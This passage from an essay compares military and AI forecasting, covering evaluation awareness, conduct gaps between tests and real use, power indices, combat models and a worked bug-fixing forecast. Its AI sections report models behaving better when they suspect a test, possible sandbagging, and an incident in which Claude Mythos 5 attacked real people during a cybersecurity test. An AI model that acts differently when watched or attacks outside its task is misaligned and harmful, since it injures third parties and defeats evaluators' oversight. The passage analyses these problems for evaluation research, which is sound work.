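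According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is probably relevant to Mythos 5.2 too. But peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, called it very tentative, and tested the one change that seemed most likely to have an effect.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models behaved less safely in the tests, so a forecaster who relied on the tests would have expected more unsafe behaviour than occurred in real use.

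Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference to their results, but the results improved substantially when Hsu and Arnesen told them the test's correct purpose and worsened when they gave a false one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, a model might treat a warning as an obstacle in a test of persistence and continue, although it would have stopped at the same warning in a customer's system.

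These findings can be reconciled. The sentence peralice added mentioned a benchmark of "agent behaviour", so it revealed the test and also hinted at its purpose. The Soviet organisers of the 1955 air show knew what the attachés had come to count, whereas an AI model often has to infer what its testers are looking for.

A simple formula shows how large the resulting error can be. If *q* is the share of runs in which the model thinks it is in a test, *a* is its rate of bad conduct in those runs and *b* is its rate in the others, then

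overall rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

The table uses invented rates for three models. Each suspects a test in 96% of runs during testing and 30% in ordinary use.

| Model's behaviour | *a* | *b* | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better when it suspects a test | 2% | 20% | 2.7% | 14.6% |
| Worse when it suspects a test | 20% | 2% | 19.3% | 7.4% |
| Unchanged | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

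The test makes the first model look more than five times safer than it is and the second 2.6 times more dangerous. The third model's result is accurate, although it suspects a test as often as the others. Anthropic aims for Claude to be like the third model. In its published principles, it allows Claude to say that it thinks it is in a test, but asks it to behave as if the consequences may be real.

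### Why conduct is harder to predict than maximum ability

Evaluation awareness can't give a model abilities it lacks. If a model breaks into a test network or proves a theorem, and a sound check confirms the result, the success counts whatever the model believed about the situation. The tester can therefore treat the best result as a lower limit on the model's maximum ability, which may be higher if the model sandbagged.

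A forecast of conduct concerns what a model usually does when it could do several things, so a model that can behave well in a test may still behave badly elsewhere. Good conduct is particularly weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere if it recognised the test as a test.

Suppose a model is either sound, with a 1% chance of misbehaving in any test, or flawed. The flawed model misbehaves in 30% of tests it doesn't recognise but in only 3% of those it does:

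1. If the model recognises none of ten tests, a sound model has a 90% chance of passing them all and a flawed one has a 3% chance. Ten clean results favour the sound model by about 32 to 1.
2. If it recognises all ten, the chances are 90% and 74%. The same ten results favour the sound model by only 1.2 to 1.
3. A single case of misbehaviour favours the flawed model by 30 to 1 in an unrecognised test, and still by 3 to 1 in a recognised one.

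Bad conduct is informative even when the model believes the situation isn't real. The AI Security Institute saw this in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with a cybersecurity test it was taking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

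Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a test can reveal a real fault and still exaggerate how often it will appear, especially if the model has misunderstood what the test is for.

Better disguises for tests may help for a while, but models are improving at recognising when they are being tested. Testers can also measure how much this awareness affects a model's behaviour by running the same task several times with different statements about whether it is a test and what the test is for. If the behaviour hardly changes, the awareness matters less. But the model may not believe the statements, so testers also need to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI has begun to track that difference, which requires records of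 real use that outside testers seldom have.

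## Scoring past estimates and stating a new forecast

The campaigns of 1940, 1991 and 2022 are famous partly because the estimates were so wrong. Fewer people write about wars that went as the counts suggested, like Germany's invasion of Denmark in April 1940, when the Danish government surrendered within hours. Famous failures can show how estimates fail, but not how often. Finding the failure rate requires choosing cases by a rule that ignores the result, such as every war in a certain period, and scoring all of them.

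### How often the stronger side on paper wins

Ludvík's *The Poverty of Statistics* compares measures of military power with the outcomes of the nine great power conflicts of the last 160 years. The state with the higher military spending won six, and the state with the larger peacetime army won four.

Nine cases are too few to tell whether spending is a useless guide to the winner or an excellent one. Tossing a coin would pick at least six winners out of nine about a quarter of the time, and a record of six out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Army size did worse, with four out of nine, but nine cases are also too few to rule out that it helps.

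Researchers who want more cases have to include smaller wars, and they usually measure power with the *Composite Indicator of National Capability*, or CINC. It averages a state's share of the world total for six things:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + soldiers + military spending) / 6

A state with 10% of the world's people and soldiers, but 4% of each of the other four measures, has a score of 6%. The *capability ratio* compares two states by dividing one state's score by the sum of both scores. If the opponent's score is 2%, the ratio is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75.

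Biddle, whose study of the battle of 73 Easting had appeared in 1996, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that standard measures like these predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. He focused instead on force employment, or how armies use their forces, and especially on what he called the *modern system*, in which troops use cover, spread out, fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and move in small groups. He tested this theory with statistics, computer simulation and three battles, including the German spring offensive of 1918 and a British attack in Normandy in 1944.

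His statistical case is weaker than the coin-flip comparison suggests. One of his tests compared material strength with casualty ratios, which measure how well each soldier fights more than which side wins. Suppose a poor country with a million soldiers wins a war by destroying an army of 150,000, but loses 300,000 of its own, or two for each enemy soldier. Comparing the sizes of the armies would have predicted the winner correctly but would have looked useless when tested against the casualty ratio.

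A more general difficulty is that governments avoid wars they are sure to lose. Suppose there are 100 quarrels between states. In 80 of them one side has far larger forces, and it gets its way in 76. The other 20 are close, and the side with slightly larger forces gets its way in 10. Counting forces would then predict 86% of the quarrels correctly. But if the weaker side gives in without a fight in 60 of the lopsided quarrels, only 40 become wars, 20 lopsided and 20 close. At the same rates, the stronger side wins 29 of those, or 73%. Counting forces looks less accurate in the record of wars because most of the quarrels that were easy to predict never led to one.

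*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) reduced this problem by studying militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. It still found that the capability ratio predicts how disputes end barely better than random guessing. Many disputes end in stalemate, and the ratio doesn't predict stalemates well because it is designed to identify the stronger side.

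Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to combine the same underlying data, instead of averaging the numbers with equal weights. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score gives a probability for each possible outcome. It predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio.

The tenfold improvement may be less impressive than it sounds, because the capability ratio set a very low standard. If the ratio removed 1% of the error that a guesser makes, a method ten times as good would remove only 10%. The improvement still matters for the argument about counting, because Carroll and Kenkel used the same kind of material data that Biddle had criticised. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from a poor formula that did not use all the information in the counts.

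Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, proposed a simpler repair in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He thought that indicators such as CINC exaggerate the power of large, poor countries, which use up most of what they produce in feeding, policing and protecting their own people. His measure multiplies a country's economic output by its output per person:

power = GDP × GDP per person

Suppose country A has 400 million people who each produce $1,000 a year, and country B has 30 million who each produce $4,000. A's economy is more than three times as large, $400 billion against $120 billion. But B leads by 20% on Beckley's measure because its output per person is four times as high. Nineteenth-century China and Britain, one of the rivalries Beckley examined, were in a similar position. He also found that, across two centuries of wars and disputes, his measure identified the winner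 more often than either GDP or CINC did.

Beckley's measure improves on adding up steel and soldiers, but it doesn't account for where a war is fought or how much each side cares about the result. It would have favoured the United States over the Taliban by an enormous margin. It would also have favoured Russia over Ukraine in 2022, since Russia had a larger economy and higher output per person.

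Governments have information that an index leaves out, including their own war plans, their intelligence reports and how determined they are. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states which started wars won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. If states start wars because they expect to win, these rates are a rough score of their estimates, and the drop suggests that the estimates have become much less accurate.

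The success rate is only a rough score because a government may start a war it expects to lose if waiting seems worse, or to gain something short of victory. A war the attacker doesn't win may also end in a draw. Even so, a success rate of a third gives a forecaster good reason to discount an attacker's confidence, including that of Putin's planners, who allowed ten days for the invasion of Ukraine.

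These studies suggest that material strength is a reasonable starting point for a forecast but isn't enough on its own. A forecaster might begin with a 60% or 70% chance of victory for the side with the larger and richer economy, then adjust that figure for the particular war. The statistics don't support starting at 95% or ignoring material strength.

### The base of sand

Defence ministries have tried to do better than a ratio by building models of combat. In 1989, people who had built and used such models met at RAND to discuss their flaws. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) sets out the group's concerns and concludes that the Pentagon was becoming critically dependent on models that in many cases stood on "a base of sand", because nobody had checked the models' assumptions about war well enough.

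Military organisations often accepted a new model if it produced the same results as the old one, only faster. War games divided the map into hexagons and gave each one average terrain, so officers came to believe that some passable regions were impassable. French commanders had made the same mistake about the Ardennes without using a computer. The models also underestimated the effect of surprise and fast movement, which taught officers that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers.

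In early 1989, NATO governments wanted to know how far they could cut their forces before they had too few units to cover the front. Estimates of the minimum ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. The analysts who presented them did not at first discuss the uncertainty or mention that the estimates disagreed. When the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait in November 1990, most of the analysts' models assumed that the Americans would be defending.

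More detail did not necessarily help. Funding organisations liked models that calculated fights between individual weapons, but each added weapon required more figures that nobody knew well. Some of these models predicted losses far higher than any army had ever suffered. Analysts also compared types of division using much simpler weapon scores, like the ADEs of the NATO debate. Light infantry always scored badly, even though more detailed studies that included terrain found it good value for some missions.

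Davis and Blumenthal also wrote that the raw force ratio had historically borne no relationship to who won battles. A model's results make sense once it adjusts the numbers for terrain, preparation, training and organisation, and the ratio of these *effective* forces does matter. But analysts may not know the size of those adjustments until the battle is over, so a model can explain a past war much better than it can predict a future one. In March 1991, for example, Dupuy's model gave nearly the right casualties after he had corrected its inputs.

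They proposed an Office of Military Science in the Pentagon as a remedy. It would pay for historical research, journals and textbooks, help agencies exchange models and data, and sponsor direct comparisons between rival models. It would publish the results, including any disagreement about what they meant. They did not want it to approve models for everyone else, because a model that suits one study may be wrong for another, and they thought central approval would cause "bureaucratic mischief".

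They also wanted the Pentagon to distinguish between *research models*, which gather what people know about combat and where they disagree, and *application models*, which are simpler tools for a particular decision. A research model may be too complicated to answer a minister's question, while a scientist may need to see assumptions that aren't visible in an application model.

Colleagues who read Davis and Blumenthal's draft objected that it left out the good news that people were already working effectively on many of the problems. Davis and Blumenthal agreed that there had been many successes but kept their general criticism. Incentives may explain why the problems lasted. One observer told them that modellers competed so fiercely for money and influence that exposing one's work to professional criticism "is to commit suicide".

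The complaint was made before 1991 and continued afterwards. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) traces it to a 1972 survey for RAND, which found basic research so neglected that it favoured cutting spending on models to fund more research. According to the institute, the models of 2017 had many of the same weaknesses. Some still calculated losses with Lanchester's equations, although several studies had found that these could not reproduce real ground combat. The institute has long argued for models based on historical battles, so it has a stake in the dispute.

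Two modellers replied in the comments. One had helped develop WARSIM, an Army training simulation, and corrected the institute's claim that the simulation used Lanchester's equations. WARSIM calculates the chance that each shot hits and what damage it does, then adjusts for things like training and lack of sleep. He had occasionally compared its data with historical results, but lacked the time and staff to do so for everything. He said it appeared good enough for training, but didn't claim that it could predict a war.

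That defence is fair for training, since an exercise can teach officers to coordinate their units even if its casualty figures are wrong. It doesn't hold when someone uses the same software to decide how many divisions to buy.

In the other reply, the commenter wrote that the Army tests its campaign models quite extensively and has compared them with the 2003 invasion of Iraq since 2007. This answers the charge that nobody checks the models against a real war. But the modellers already know how that invasion went, and they can keep adjusting a model until it fits. Iraq was also a weak opponent, so a good fit may be weak evidence that the model would predict a war with a strong one. A harder test would be to freeze the model before a war, give it only what analysts knew at the time, and publish the result whatever happened.

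### Forecasts of AI test scores

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how AI models would score on several benchmarks over the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the first year's results with the forecasts. Progress was much faster than the forecasters expected on both MATH and MMLU, and somewhat slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition could withstand deliberate tampering.

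The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the rest were experts on particular risks. They estimated, among other things, the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

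By 2025 some forecasters were instead predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project that April, predicted a SWE-bench Verified score for mid-2025. In early 2026 the project graded its predictions and estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
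| MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | too low |
| Olympiad gold by 2025, superforecasters | 2.3% chance | happened | too low |
| Olympiad gold by 2025, experts | 8.6% chance | happened | too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025, *AI 2027* | 85% | about 75% | too high |

These errors are hard to compare in percentage points. A forecast of 13% can be up to 87 points too low, but a forecast of 85% can be at most 15 points too low, so forecasts for a new, hard benchmark have more room to be too low. Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. On MATH, the odds of a correct answer were nearly seven times what the forecasters predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, they were about half what *AI 2027* predicted. The 2021 forecasters made the larger error by either measure.

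Few questions in the table are independent, either. MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, and the same advance in reasoning could have made every mathematics forecast wrong. A forecaster who concluded from four underestimates and one overestimate that forecasts are too low 80% of the time would be counting one surprise several times.

In 2026 most of the errors were underestimates again. The METR researcher who predicted in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year gave up that forecast in February. AISI expected its Zero Energy cyber range to last much longer than it did. By May, METR also considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its tasks could not have shown whether a model had reached the predicted 24 hours. Anyone forecasting a test score more than a few months ahead should check that the test could still measure a score at the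 top of the predicted range.

### Forecasts of what AI does in use

Far fewer forecasts of field results have been scored. A benchmark produces a number within days, but a firm that buys an AI system rarely writes down beforehand how much it expects to gain, and measuring the gain may take months.

METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers is one of the few good cases for scoring forecasts. Forecasters expected AI tools to cut the time the work took by between 24% and 39%, but it took 19% longer. They greatly overestimated the benefit, whereas most people who had forecast AI test scores a few years earlier had guessed too low.

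Forecasts are not always too low for scores and too high for real work. At the start of 2025, the organisation AI Digest surveyed people about where AI would be by the end of that year. The typical respondent was somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but expected the leading AI companies to have only about half the combined revenue they turned out to have.

Revenue and saved time are both field results, but they measure different things. Customers may pay for a tool because they hope it will help, because they enjoy using it or because a competitor has it. The programmers in METR's study still believed AI had made them faster after it had slowed them down, and people with that belief would presumably renew their subscriptions. High revenue therefore shows that people want AI systems, but it is weaker evidence that the systems help them get more done.

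Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct for the errors with a single rule such as "add 20%". Scores in a fast-moving area have often come in above the forecast, especially when the starting score was low. Estimates of time saved have been too high where the forecaster inferred the benefit directly from the model's ability and left out the time people spend checking its work. Each kind of forecast needs its own record of past errors, and the record for field results is still too short to support a reliable correction.

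### Where the comparison with war breaks down

An AI tester can observe more repetitions of one event in a few weeks than a military historian can find in more than a century of wars. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra against the same network 12 times, at a median cost of $168 per successful attack. Ludvík could find only nine great power conflicts in 160 years.

Testers can also bring the test close to the real task, for example by giving a model last month's bug reports from the firm that wants to use it. This is the best reason to think that AI forecasters can do better than the people who forecast the wars of 1991 and 2022, who could not run a comparable trial. A forecaster who relies on a public score when a trial on real work is possible does not have that excuse.

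AI forecasters have many more observations than military analysts, but those observations go out of date sooner. The French army changed little between 1939 and 1940, so what an analyst learned about it remained useful until the battle. Companies replace AI models within months, so a careful trial that takes half a year may give accurate results about a model that nobody still uses.

Forecasters of AI also usually want to predict a rate, whereas a government at war gets one result. A firm can use a model on thousands of bugs, and little harm follows if the model fails on a few more than expected. Marshall's and Cohen's warnings about confident estimates therefore apply less to routine office work, where a forecaster can start small and correct the estimate every week.

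Some AI forecasts do resemble forecasts of war. Nobody can run repeated trials of a successful attack on a country's electricity grid, and the attacker and the defender would both adapt. A forecaster estimating the probability of such an attack next year has tests on cyber ranges and small incidents as evidence, much as NATO's analysts had exercises and photographs. A precise probability deserves as much suspicion as a precise casualty estimate for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

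### A worked forecast

Suppose a software firm is considering using an AI model to fix its reported bugs. The model solves 80% of the 500 problems in a public programming test. The firm wants to know how many of the next 100 suitable bugs the model will fix well enough for the firm to use its work.

The forecaster first fixes the conditions:

- The firm uses one named version of the model for eight weeks, with the same scaffold as in the public test and one attempt per bug.
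- The firm draws the 100 bugs at random from those that its own programmers would expect to fix within an hour.
- A repair counts as a success if the programmer responsible for that part of the code accepts it after no more than one round of comments.
- Reviewers see the model's repairs mixed with repairs by colleagues, without labels.

The forecaster then multiplies the score by an adjustment for each difference between the test and the firm. Each adjustment has a central value and a range that the forecaster is about 90% sure contains the right one:

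| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test problems passed | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Private code instead of public code | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Better or worse elicitation than in the test | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Share of passing repairs that a reviewer accepts | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Share of bugs with a working copy and the right permissions | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The range for the test score covers only the sampling error from using 500 items. The private-code adjustment allows for memorised answers, which raised the score from 60% to 68% in the earlier invented example. The elicitation range matches the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores under Anthropic's two methods, 77.2% and 82.0%.

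The low figure for acceptance is METR's result for older models, which had no chance to respond to comments. The forecaster expects a newer model with one round of revision to do better, but the range is wide because the size of the improvement is a guess. The last row is also a judgement, and the firm could replace it with a measurement by checking 30 of its bugs.

Multiplying the central values gives

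0.80 × 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.45

or 45 accepted repairs out of 100. Multiplying all the low values gives 23, and multiplying all the high ones gives 75. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all five are unlikely to go the same way. The forecaster can allow for this by measuring how far each low value is from its centre on a logarithmic scale, squaring these distances, adding them and taking the square root, then doing the same for the high values. The result is a range of 31 to 60.

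The 100 bugs are only a sample, so chance adds a little more uncertainty and widens the range to 29–63. If the firm's code is very untidy, several adjustments could be too generous at once, and the forecaster should widen the range again, mostly by lowering the bottom end.

Uncertainty about the acceptance rate accounts for about half the width of the range. If the forecaster knew that reviewers would accept 70% of passing repairs, the range before sampling would shrink from 31–60 to about 38–52. The firm would therefore learn more from asking its reviewers to judge 30 sample repairs than from waiting for a more precise test score.

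OpenAI's figures provide a separate, rough check on the 45% forecast. Its agents completed about 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October 2026. Those tasks were longer than the firm's bugs, which should make them harder, but the agents had expert users and a very large budget. The closeness of the two percentages is partly luck, but a forecast of 90% or 5% would have needed a special explanation for differing so much from OpenAI's result.

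The forecaster can now write, "Under these conditions, the firm will accept 45 of the 100 repairs, and I am 90% sure the number will be between 29 and 63." A result outside that range would count against the forecast. A result of 80, which a buyer might have expected from the test score, would be far outside it.

The forecast lapses if the firm switches models before the eight weeks are over. To avoid the excuse Epstein made in 1991, the forecaster should say in advance how likely a switch is, perhaps 20%, and give the firm a separate estimate for the newer model.

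Suppose the firm will buy the system only if it accepts at least half the repairs. The forecast implies a 35% chance of that. The *Brier score* measures how good such a probability was once the result is known. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the firm accepts 42 repairs, the event didn't happen, and the forecaster scores 0.35², or 0.12. Someone who always answers 50% would score 0.25. A buyer who took the 80% test score at face value, and was therefore 99% sure that the firm would accept at least half, would score 0.98.

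If the firm accepted 55 repairs instead, the buyer would score almost zero and the forecaster 0.42, although 55 is well within the forecaster's range and far below the buyer's 80. The worse method can get the better score on a single project, so the firm should score both methods over many projects before deciding which to trust.

It should also record where each repair failed. In the central forecast, 90 of the 100 bugs have the necessary support, the model produces a passing repair for 65, and reviewers accept 45. If the firm accepts only 25 repairs because half the bugs had no working copy of the code, a better model would hardly help. If 65 repairs pass and reviewers reject 40 of them, the firm needs to find out why.
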